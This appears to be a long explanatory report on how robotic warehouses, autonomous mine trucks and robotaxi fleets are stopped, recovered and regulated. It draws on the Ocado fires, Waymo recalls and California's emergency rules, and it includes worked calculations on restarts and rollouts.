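The fire authority put the delay between ignition and the emergency call at 60 minutes, but these times are 53 minutes apart. Ocado's engineers spent part of the delay trying to fight the fire themselves. According to Ocado's explanation in Euronews (2019), a fault in a first-generation charging unit set fire to a robot's plastic lid.

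The fire authority concluded that the fire grew significantly while the sprinklers were off. It had some interest in reaching that conclusion, because its report also asked members to reaffirm a policy of promoting sprinklers. But the camera footage and the sequence of events support the conclusion and cast doubt on Ocado's early assurances. On the day of the fire, the company told investors that "all relevant safety measures were carried out as planned" (Ocado Group, *Incident at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre*, 2019). A day later it admitted that the fire "was not contained as we believed" (Ocado Group, *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre*, 2019).

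It is less clear what happened to the robots. Some firefighters said robots kept moving on the grid while crews fought the fire, according to The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters*. Fire Magazine's *Robot wars* emphasizes instead that staff began shutting down operations quickly but needed time to finish. The fire authority's two public reports do not record when the robots stopped.

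Those reports give different numbers of robots. The first gives over 500 and the second, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), gives over 1,000. The Times counted 1,110 robots at the site and 600 in the area that caught fire, which may explain the difference. An officer checking whether every robot had stopped would first have needed the correct total.

Stopping every robot would have made the grid safer for crews but would not have put out the fire. The goods stood in a dense block without the aisles of an ordinary warehouse, and the building had no openings high up, so crews cut holes in the roof to reach the flames. Nearly 100 neighbours had to evacuate because the refrigeration system had a tank of ammonia on the roof. After four days the building was a total loss.

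Ocado removed the plastic lids from its robots, added smoke detectors and planned to add heat sensors, according to Euronews. Removing the lids leaves less fuel for a fire, and the detectors and sensors address the half-hour in which nobody noticed this one. The replacement warehouse began full operations about two and a half years after the fire, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire*. It can handle up to 59,000 deliveries a week, compared with the 30,000 orders a week the old one processed.

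### Erith, July 2021

The second fire, on 16 July 2021, did far less damage. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 800 staff left Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, before firefighters arrived. The brigade took the call at 12:42 pm and had the fire, which it described as very deep-seated, under control at 2:17 the next morning. Even a small fire in a grid can therefore take more than 13 hours to control.

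Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to a collision between three robots. The fire brigade had listed the cause as under investigation the day after the fire, so this explanation rests on the company's word. Ocado did not explain how staff first noticed the fire or how they stopped the other robots.

The collision is surprising because Ocado designed its control system to prevent collisions. Ingenia's *Hives of activity* describes how the system gives each robot clearance to move to a particular place on the grid. When the robot leaves a square, it reports that another robot may enter. If a robot breaks down, the squares it occupies stay reserved, so other robots should not hit it. But a robot that overshoots its stopping point can enter a square reserved for another.

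Ocado has not confirmed whether that happened at Erith. In Ocado Group's *Earnings Call Transcript*, an analyst suggested that the robots had failed to stop on their mark, and chief executive Tim Steiner replied that it was slightly more complicated. He said that earlier tests had shown the robots could withstand a type of collision that occasionally happened. This time, he said, two robots collided and hit a third, and one of them penetrated something it should not have been able to reach. He did not name the part. Tests of crashes between two machines may therefore miss the damage that can occur when a third is in the way, which is more likely on a crowded floor.

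Ocado ran the older robots more slowly and with more space between them while it designed, tested and fitted two small hardware changes. Steiner said the newer robots did not have the weakness.

The company also credited the fire precautions it had introduced after Andover with limiting the damage at Erith to less than 1% of the grid. That is plausible, but other differences between the fires could also explain the smaller loss. The Andover fire began with a charging fault at night, and the Erith fire began with a collision at midday. At Erith, staff evacuated and the sprinklers operated, while at Andover staff fought the fire themselves and turned the sprinklers off.

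### Why closing one zone can hold up a whole site

Erith sent out its first orders within a week. Yet in its *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021), Ocado Group estimated a loss of around 300,000 orders, worth about £35 million, in the seven weeks after the fire. That is about 43,000 orders a week, compared with the company's average of 338,000 at the time. It did not expect full capacity until the end of November, four and a half months after the fire. Much of the loss came from replacing damaged stock and running the remaining robots cautiously, rather than from the missing piece of grid.

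Closing a zone even briefly can affect many orders if customers buy many items at once. The table shows the share of orders that would need an item from a closed zone, assuming each product is stored in only one place and products are spread at random.

| Share of products in the closed zone | Orders of 1 item | Orders of 10 items | Orders of 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
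| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |

A typical Ocado grocery order has 50 items, according to Ingenia. Closing 5% of an Ocado warehouse's floor for an hour could therefore delay almost every order, while the same closure would delay few orders at a warehouse that ships single items. The manager of the grocery warehouse has a much stronger reason to put off closing a zone, even when the danger to a worker is the same.

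Operators can reduce this pressure by designing warehouses so that part of the floor can close while the rest keeps running. If each product were in two random places, closing 5% of the floor would affect only about 12% of 50-item orders. Ocado already scatters its bins through the grid instead of grouping them by product, and it can take a faulty robot off the grid while the others continue. Smaller zones with several routes between them also help. These measures make the safe choice less disruptive, so staff have less reason to delay it.

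Partial closure works for a fallen box or a broken robot, but a fire can cross a boundary that exists only in software. An operator therefore needs a separate rule for when to clear the whole building, and that rule should not depend on someone weighing lost orders in the middle of the night. Insurance Journal reported that Andover handled about 10% of Ocado's orders, so one decision there could affect a substantial part of the company's business. Nothing in the fire authority's reports shows that this influenced the engineers.

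### Network and cloud outages

Robot warehouses depend heavily on communications. Ocado's control system contacts each robot ten times a second over a private mobile network, and the robots pass one another with less than 10 millimetres to spare. Fire Magazine gives their top speed as 4 metres a second, so a robot can travel 40 centimetres between messages. If the network failed, all the robots on a grid would have to stop almost at once.

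A cloud failure could spread further, because many buildings may use the same service. Amazon has said that its robots use AWS, its cloud business, but not how long they could work without it. An AWS outage in December 2021 disrupted the apps that Amazon's warehouse and delivery workers used to scan parcels and find routes, but this doesn't show that any robots stopped. Many sites may also share DeepFleet, an AI model for its robot fleet that Amazon introduced in 2025, as described in Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*.

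Little public information exists about such failures. Private warehouse operators seldom disclose incidents, and an hour-long stoppage on a robot floor doesn't block streets or strand passengers, so a lack of reported outages is poor evidence that they are rare. Even the Andover fire, which drew hundreds of firefighters, left enough unexplained that a fire specialist writing for IFSEC Global called for a full and transparent report.

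### Are robotic warehouses safer for workers?

The evidence on injuries is better, although the studies seem to disagree. An April 2025 study in *ILR Review* compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones. Severe injuries were 40% lower at the robotic sites, but minor injuries linked to repetitive movement were 77% higher, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). In Reddit posts that the researchers analysed, workers described the robotic sites as less physically tiring but more mentally draining, because the work was faster and more repetitive.

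The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, found higher overall injury rates at Amazon's robotic sites, using figures for 2017 to 2020 that Amazon had submitted to the US government. It also surveyed nearly 1,000 workers online, who blamed robots for a faster pace, but people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Amazon reported that its recordable and lost-time injury rates were both lower at robotic sites in 2022, but it gave no figures or method.

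These results may be compatible. If severe injuries fall by 40% and all minor injuries rise by 77%, the total rises whenever a conventional site has more than about one minor injury for every two severe ones. A site with 10 severe and 8 minor injuries would go from 18 injuries to about 20, although severe injuries would fall to 6. The results also cover different years, and Amazon may have changed its robots or working methods in between.

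Amazon did not choose at random which buildings got robots, and this weakens all the comparisons. Robotic sites may be newer or busier, or may handle smaller goods, and any of these differences could change the injury rate. The comparisons also combine injuries from lifting and repetitive work with any from collisions, and only a small part of the workforce walks onto the robot floor, so they can't show whether zone closures and vests protect those people. An operator could answer that question by publishing how many times people enter the floor each year and how often a robot moves inside a closed zone.

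## How is a stopped fleet brought back into service?

Recovery can be more dangerous than the stop because it sends people in among stationary machines. In Western Australia, for example, two mine trucks drove off as operators tried to board them. The regulator, DMIRS, explained the cause in Significant Incident Report 286 in May 2021.

### Two trucks that were only waiting

When the communications trailer failed and the trucks stopped, staff believed that every vehicle nearby, crewed or driverless, had lost its connection and that no truck could restart by itself. They sent the operators to the trucks and gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

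Both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost their connections, and the control system was keeping the trucks out of the safety zones around those vehicles. When somebody deactivated the last of these vehicles, its zone disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice, the signal for moving forward, and resumed their last command. One operator got into the cab of the first truck and took control. The other operator got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

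So a step that staff took to recover the trucks set them moving. The trucks were in exception mode, which ends when the obstruction clears, not in suspended mode, which would have made them safe to approach. Lights on each truck showed its mode, but the operators did not notice them. DMIRS suggested that earlier communications faults may have made the operators less alert to danger. The trucks also failed to detect a person about to board.

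The regulator told mines to review their boarding procedures and ensure that:

- safe ways of working follow the manufacturer's recommendations
- staff receive training, and supervisors watch them work to check that they follow it
- somebody assesses the risk wherever staff may override a safety control
- people can recognise in the field when a truck is safe to approach, and otherwise stay away
- communications networks are robust
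- mines consider moving trucks by remote driving or a "follow me" mode, so that nobody has to board

Making the truck's state easy to recognise is probably the most valuable of these. Training helps, but someone who is sure a truck has lost its connection has little reason to look for a light that would show otherwise.

The danger was foreseeable. Eight months before the incident report, the NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) said that mines in New South Wales should assess, among other risks, those of approaching a machine to recover it, isolating it and selecting its mode. It gave death as the worst reasonable outcome of one person encountering a moving driverless machine.

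### Waiting and locked states

A waiting machine moves again when some condition changes, such as the road clearing or the connection returning, while a locked machine stays still until a person deliberately releases it. Fleets need both states, because haulage would soon stop if a controller had to release every truck that gave way to a water cart. A rule that a waiting machine must be locked before anybody walks up to it would have protected the two operators.

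The lock has to work from a distance, or the person applying it faces the danger it is meant to remove. Caterpillar's *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012) describes a device that people carry in the company's autonomous zones to stop every driverless truck within about 300 metres. Its signal does not depend on the normal control system, so it works even when the control room can't reach the truck. Each truck records which devices have stopped it and stays locked until each of them has sent a "clear" message. A controller then has to assign the truck a new task, so it can't drive off on its last command.

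Factories follow the same principle when technicians isolate a machine for repair. Under OSHA's *Release from Lockout/Tagout*, staff inspect the machine, check that everyone is clear and tell those affected before it starts. Each person removes their own lock.

Somebody eventually goes home with a personal lock still in place, so a site needs a way to override it, but Report 286 lists the ability to override critical safety controls among the contributory causes. Requiring a supervisor to find the missing person before overriding the lock is slow, but it is much safer than letting any controller override it to get the trucks moving.

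### The order of recovery

These incidents and rules suggest a sequence that should work for most fleets:

1. **Establish each machine's state.** Staff need to know whether it is waiting, locked, switched off or out of contact. They treat an unknown state as able to move.
2. **Lock it.** Only a deliberate act by a person should release it.
3. **Clear people from its path.** Anyone who has to stay works only beside locked machines.
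4. **Find the cause.** A restart before this step may repeat the stoppage.
5. **Move the machines in an order that frees the others.** Staff unlock each one only when its way out is clear.
6. **Test a few.** They should meet the conditions that caused the trouble.
7. **Restart the rest in groups.** Each group waits until the one before it is working normally.

Some steps can overlap. If a car is blocking a fire station, a crew may have to tow it away before engineers find the software fault that stopped it. Locking should still come before anyone approaches, however urgent the job. Clearpath Robotics, which makes mobile robots, likewise tells staff to put a robot in an emergency stop state or shut it down completely before moving it by hand.

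The code of practice from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum covers calibration and tests after a repair, a system change or a return to autonomous service. It also suggests restricted modes of operation after some less serious faults. For example, a truck might run at half speed for its first few trips. That limits the harm if the diagnosis was wrong, but it can hide a fault that appears only at full speed.

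### Collecting machines that can't drive away

The San Francisco power cut led to at least 63 retrievals of robotaxis. Suppose an operator has 10 crews and each retrieval takes 45 minutes, including travel. Sixty-three retrievals would take about 47 crew-hours. The crews would finish in five and a quarter hours, because three of them would have to make a seventh trip.

With 21 crews, each would make three trips and finish in two and a quarter hours. But whatever stopped the cars may also slow the tow trucks. If traffic doubled the time for each car, the original 10 crews would need ten and a half hours.

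Getting cars to leave by themselves speeds up recovery far more than hiring crews does. If all 829 Waymo cars in the blackout area had needed a crew, 10 crews would have taken about 62 hours.

The order of retrieval matters because stopped machines block one another. Smith, who has seen this happen with robotaxis, points out that some may have to move before others can, or together with them. That is difficult for an operator whose remote assistance treats each car as an independent case. For example, if one dead car blocked a narrow street with 11 working cars behind it, a crew that went there first would free all 12 in 45 minutes. If the crew left the dead car until last, the 11 working cars would be stuck for over five hours.

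A control room could record, for each stopped machine, which others have to move first. It would then send crews first to any machine blocking an ambulance or a fire engine, and next to the one whose removal frees the most others. Sometimes the machines block each other in a loop, as when four cars around a city block each wait for the next. No car in the loop can go forward, so somebody has to tow or reverse one of them.

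Police and firefighters often reach a stopped car before the operator's crew does. Smith argues that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. The operator pays for an extra tow crew but not for a fire engine's lost time, which gives it a reason to keep too few crews.

Companies could reply that cities also clear away human-driven cars that break down, and that safer cars mean less work for emergency services. This is a fair answer for scattered breakdowns, but a weaker one when dozens of cars stop during an emergency, when a city can least spare its fire crews. Charging the operator for each car that public employees have to move would shift some of the cost back to the company.

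Emergency workers face the same uncertainty as the mine operators. A robotaxi waiting for a remote assistant may get its answer and start moving while a firefighter is standing beside it. Its sensors should detect the firefighter, but a lock that any emergency worker could apply, with a light to show that it is engaged, would be better protection.

### Why the fleet should not restart all at once

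After a long stoppage, all the machines have to reconnect at the same time. Each may also have to download a map or an update, charge, or wait for a person's confirmation before it moves. A system that handles this work easily over a day can fail when it all arrives within a minute.

Suppose 3,000 machines each download 500 megabytes over a shared connection of 10 gigabits a second. The connection can carry the whole load in 20 minutes. If all the machines start together, each gets an equal share and needs the full 20 minutes. But if the software times out after five minutes and restarts the download from the beginning, no machine ever finishes. If the machines start in groups of 500, one group after another, each download takes 200 seconds, and all six groups finish in the same 20 minutes.

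Chargers limit a restart in a similar way. If all 120 trucks at the Zhundong coal mine needed an hour's charge after a pause, the last trucks would finish after five hours, because the mine has 28 charging points. The mine can shorten the disruption by sending each truck back to work as soon as it is charged.

Staff time is harder to plan, because machines that are already back at work still need help. In the earlier example, 1,000 machines each normally send two one-minute requests an hour to a pool of 40 people. If each machine also needs a two-minute check when it restarts, and all 1,000 restart together, the checks alone will occupy all 40 people for 50 minutes. Some machines may spend that time standing in a road or an aisle.

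If the machines restart in groups of 100, the first group takes five minutes. Once 900 machines are working, their ordinary requests keep 30 people busy, which leaves 10 for the last group, so that group takes 20 minutes. The whole restart takes a little over an hour and a half, but the machines do nearly all their waiting where the operator has parked them. If the operator keeps the pace of the first few groups, a queue will build up towards the end, so the groups should get smaller or start further apart as more machines return to work.

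### Releasing new software in stages

If a software fault caused the stop, the fleet may come back with new software, which can have faults of its own. Operators usually install an update on a few machines, watch them, and then extend it to more. This gradual rollout limits the damage from common faults but is poor at finding rare ones.

Take a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 machine-hours. Thirty machines running for a day provide 720 machine-hours. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is:

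1 − e^(−720/10,000) = 0.07

A test that small would miss the fault 93% of the time. A fleet of 3,000 machines would then have about seven cases of it on its first day with the new software.

| Machines with the update | Time | Expected cases | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 day | 0.07 | 7% |
| 30 | 1 week | 0.5 | 40% |
| 300 | 1 day | 0.7 | 51% |
| 300 | 1 week | 5 | 99% |
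| 3,000 | 1 day | 7 | 99.9% |

A first day with no cases is weak evidence. After 720 machine-hours without a case, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is still one case per 240 machine-hours, which would mean 300 cases a day across the whole fleet.

The hours also have to include the conditions the fix is meant to handle. Time parked at a depot adds no evidence, and a thousand hours of driving in dry weather don't test how a car handles floods. An operator testing a fix for school buses should count the school buses its cars have encountered rather than the hours they have driven.

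Rollback, which means reinstalling the previous version, limits the harm once a fault has appeared. In a staged release, where only some machines get the update at first, the fault appears later but causes fewer cases. Suppose it takes 12 hours to decide on a rollback and complete it. If all 3,000 machines have the update, the first case appears after about three hours on average, and three or four more follow before the rollback is complete. If only 300 have it, the first case takes about 33 hours to appear, and the chance of another during the rollback is about 30%.

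Rolling back to the old software doesn't help if the old version is the dangerous one. Suppose an update fixes a fault that occurs once in 1,000 machine-hours. If the operator tests the update on 300 machines for a week while 2,700 others run the old software around the clock, those 2,700 will have about 450 faults. The operator has to choose between installing a poorly tested fix quickly and keeping the fleet out of the situations where the fault occurs. Restricting the fleet is usually better if those situations are easy to identify, such as freeway driving.

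### Recalls by software update

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For robotaxis the remedy is usually new software, and the operator owns the cars, so the repair doesn't depend on private owners visiting a workshop. The recall may come after the repair. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over software that it had begun replacing with its release of 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

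Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a fault can get through a staged release. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the company's software already had a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The combination, rather than either part alone, led some cars that had stopped for a school bus to treat themselves as being in its way and drive on.

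Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. This timing fits a fault too rare to show up in a small group of cars. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October, after the incidents became more frequent. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Police issued 12 citations in all, the last on 14 November, when some cars may still have had the old software.

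Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop operating near schools at drop-off and pick-up times until its cars stopped passing school buses illegally, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo relied on the update instead. In hindsight that looks like a poor choice, because most of the reported violations came after the update, and a pause of a few hours a day on a few streets would have disrupted little of its service.

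*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, besides the Austin cases. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging but limited evidence, since police do not see every violation and schools close for the summer.

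Waymo responded differently when one of its cars drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted all the affected cars the same day, using weather limits and map changes. Waymo decided on a recall four days later, while it was still developing the final fix.

Amazon's Zoox recalled its robotaxis in July 2026 after one drove into a smoke-covered fire scene on 20 June (Barmann, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke*, 2026). It updated all 105 vehicles (Ubergizmo, *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw*, 2026). A fleet that small can be updated quickly, but it takes a long time to find out whether the fix worked. Running round the clock, 105 vehicles need about four days to accumulate 10,000 machine-hours, and very few of those hours would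 be spent near a fire.

Waymo's freeway problems provide the best example of a return to service that did not last. The dates for April to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
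| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 29 June | The last of the driverless cars receives the update |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes, followed by a halt to freeway driving |

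The measures after April dealt mainly with closures that Waymo could learn about in advance. They did not correct how the software responded to cones, which was part of the problem in May. The June update was meant to correct that response, and it also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. It evidently did not cover every kind of closure.

In November, Waymo filed two recalls on the same day. One dealt with cars that did not respond properly to people directing traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November. The other recall covers the closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that Waymo had no finished remedy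 for that problem, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

Waymo can use the incident rate to estimate roughly how long a trial of the next fix should last. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every 3.6 days. If the fix did nothing and all the cars returned to the freeways, Waymo would need about 11 days to have a 95% chance of seeing another incident. With a tenth of the cars, it would need about 109 days. Both figures are probably too low, because three of the eleven incidents happened on one day, and clustered incidents have longer gaps between clusters.

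## Who may order a fleet to stop, and how is that power kept from misuse?

An operator's staff make most decisions to pause a fleet, but public officials can make some. In California, emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, and the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend a company's permit. Emergency orders must reach the cars quickly, and anyone who breaks into the system that delivers them could also stop the cars.

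### California's emergency powers

California passed AB 1777, the law behind the emergency powers, in September 2024. The DMV adopted the detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company with driverless cars on the road must certify that:

- staff who can see the car's situation answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds
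- an official standing near a car can reach those staff within 30 seconds through a voice link
- the staff can immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs
- the company tells its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message

These duties apply to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so they do not cover the heavy driverless trucks that the same rules allow into California for the first time.

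The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, not to clearing the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the DMV chose this wording after commenters objected that its draft went further than the law. A car averaging 12 miles an hour covers about 640 metres in two minutes, so it could reach a fire several streets away before the company has to send the instruction. The car then needs time to get out, and in a traffic jam it may not be able to. During the San Francisco blackout, an order to leave would have done little for cars already waiting at dark junctions for permission to cross.

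Many people can send such a message. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* gives an open-ended list that includes dispatchers, police, firefighters and ambulance crews. They can describe the area by an address, a junction or coordinates. Under the article's definitions, an emergency has to be sudden and unexpected, so a city probably could not use the power to keep robotaxis away from a fireworks display planned months ahead, though it could once the crowds had trapped an ambulance.

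The 30-second rule is demanding because it applies even at the busiest times. Suppose 12 calls an hour arrive at random and each takes five minutes. That is enough work for one person, but by the Erlang C formula the company needs five people on duty for fewer than 1% of callers to wait longer than 30 seconds. If an emergency raises calls to 60 an hour, the company needs 11 people. With only five, everyone would be fully busy and the queue would keep growing, as it did during the December 2025 blackout.

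The May 2024 draft of the law, California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), would also have required a signal, readable from 100 feet away, showing that a car was disabled and would stay still. People on the street, such as firefighters, could then have told a disabled car from one that was only waiting. The emergency certifications in the adopted deployment rules contain no such requirement.

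### Have companies complied since July?

The public evidence is thin, and most of it concerns one night. On 4 July, three days after the emergency provisions took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco's holiday crowds. Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to the state's transportation secretary that, according to reports, "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes the letter and Waymo's reply. In the reply, as reported, Waymo says it has successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and is working with officials on the lessons, but it does not address the overrides.

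ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) cites 31 internal San Francisco Fire Department reports of incidents with autonomous vehicles, collected over several years. The department's spokesman, Mariano Elias, described fire engines that ended up nose to nose with a Waymo car that had detected the siren and stopped in front of them. Crews can scan a code on the car to report that it is in the way, but Elias said this works only some of the time. The 31 reports don't show how often such incidents happen or whether matters improved after 1 July.

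On 8 July, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers that failing to detect and respond to emergency scenes was a "functional insufficiency", and the agency planned to meet with them by the end of the month, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The letter covers the preceding months, so it is evidence of why the rules were needed, but not of how well they work.

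Data on stoppages should improve, because companies must now report immobilisations every quarter. If that duty began when the rules were approved, the first full quarter was July to September. Robotaxi operators must include the time, the place and the vehicle's identification number, so the DMV can count how many different cars stopped. Waymo has never published that number for the December blackout.

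The regular reports don't cover how quickly companies answer emergency calls or how long cars take to leave a closed area. The DMV can request records of both after an incident, but it would learn more by routinely asking every company for them, because a dispatcher who gives up after ten minutes on hold may never complain to the state.

### The freeway restriction of November 2026

The DMV first made major use of its new powers on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The order covers Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

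The DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard", which under its rules means a severe injury is substantially likely unless the state acts before finishing its investigation. A spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers and equipment in them, most recently when three did so on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The car that tried to get round a Highway Patrol roadblock also contributed to the decision, as did the failure of the restrictions and fixes that followed similar incidents in May.

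Normally the DMV gives 30 days' notice, and a company that asks in time gets a hearing before the order takes effect. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, the order applies at once. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force meanwhile. This process is quick, but the agency reviews its own decision, because the hearing officer is the DMV's director or someone the director appoints from the department's staff.

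The order came two days after the latest incident and almost six weeks after the first of the autumn. Quarterly immobilisation reports would not have revealed the problem sooner, because they leave out cars that keep moving.

California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo's cars use the same software elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo paused them in all five areas, although the order bound it only in the first two. If it had paused them only in California, cars with the same fault could have kept using freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas until those states or NHTSA acted.

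The restriction was still in force in the latest reports, from 17 and 18 November. The DMV will lift it when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The June update did not keep the cars out of closed lanes, so the DMV has reason to set a high standard of proof.

### Restricting one kind of driving or grounding the fleet

The DMV could probably have gone much further. Its rules allow it to immediately suspend a permit for any vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall. Waymo's November recall over closed lanes covered its whole driverless fleet, and the remedy was unfinished, so the rule seems to have allowed the state to ground every Waymo car in California.

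The danger was probably mostly on freeways, and if so, the narrower order was the better choice. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25, and road workers on a freeway have little protection. Passengers could still travel on other roads, and Waymo could keep collecting evidence about how its cars handle cones at lower speeds. However, the restriction moves some trips onto streets with more pedestrians and junctions, so it would have been the wrong choice if the cars had misread people as well as cones.

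The kind of restriction should therefore match the kind of fault. The rules list the measures in this table, apart from the specific uses.

| Measure | Where it works well | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cars | Remote staff or roads that a large fleet overloads | A software fault in every car, since halving the fleet only halves the incidents |
| No driving in certain areas or on certain roads | A fault that appears in a known place | A fault that could appear anywhere |
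| Limits on hours or weather | Floods, school pick-up times | Sudden events such as a power cut |
| A person in every car | Scenes that the software misreads without asking for help | Large fleets, because 3,000 cars would need 3,000 people at a time |
| Full suspension | A serious fault with an unknown cause | A fault that a smaller restriction would contain |

The California DMV also names speed limits among its new tools. The rules don't list speed limits, but they allow measures beyond those listed.

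Police officers have a much weaker power. Since 1 July they can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice doesn't stop the car or impose a fine. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, argues in ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that the consequences of a citation are what matter. By that standard, the notices are useful if the DMV counts them and restricts companies that collect too many.

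### Who supervises and who can stop a fleet elsewhere

Germany divides these powers differently. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The federal motor transport authority issues the operating permit and can withdraw it.

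Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company responsible for how a vehicle drives itself. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. The government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

China combines national guidance with local permits. In December 2023, its transport ministry issued trial guidelines that allow driverless taxis to use remote safety officers if the city agrees, with at least one officer for every three cars. Pony.ai aims for 30 cars per assistant, so a city that allows that ratio has to depart from the guidelines or count staff differently. Gioino reported that China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan stoppage. This limits how fast fleets grow but doesn't by itself stop cars that are already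 licensed.

The UN regulation on automated driving covers approving vehicles rather than running fleets. It requires the manufacturer to show that the system is safe and to monitor it in service. A national authority can withdraw an approval, but each country decides who may order cars off a street.

Unlike the others, the German rule has the advantage of identifying the person who must be able to stop a particular car. But if a supervisor had to deactivate cars individually and each took ten seconds, stopping a fleet of 1,000 would take almost three hours. A law written around single vehicles should also require a fleet-wide stop command and specify who may use it.

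### One rulebook or local control

Robotaxi companies generally want one set of national rules instead of different rules in every state and city. They have a good practical case, since the same software drives in all their markets and an engineer can't easily write a separate emergency procedure for each fire department. They also point to their safety records. If robotaxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, any rule that slows their expansion may lead to more deaths.

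The industry has already influenced California's rules. The DMV dropped a plan to make companies that run heavy trucks list every route after the industry objected that the lists would be a burden to keep up to date. It also stopped requiring reports of every time a test vehicle left automatic mode, and now requires reports only of failures that affect driving. The second change seems sensible, because the old reports included times when a driver took over out of caution, which doesn't show that anything went wrong.

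City officials reply that they deal with the consequences but have little control over the causes. The DMV licenses the driving, and the California Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for robotaxi services, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech. After 4 July, San Francisco's mayor, Lurie, therefore had to ask the state for overrides that work, more openness before, during and after major events, and proof that the cars can handle a large emergency. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Lurie had welcomed Waymo onto the car-free part of Market Street in 2025, so he is hardly an opponent of robotaxis. San Diego's council has also asked for more safeguards, according to *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026).

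Some San Franciscans want robotaxis off the streets during big events. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, told ABC7 that this could work temporarily in some situations but not permanently, because a hospital technician still has to get to work. That objection will become stronger as more people depend on robotaxis. For now, a city could close a few streets around a fireworks display and leave the service running everywhere else.

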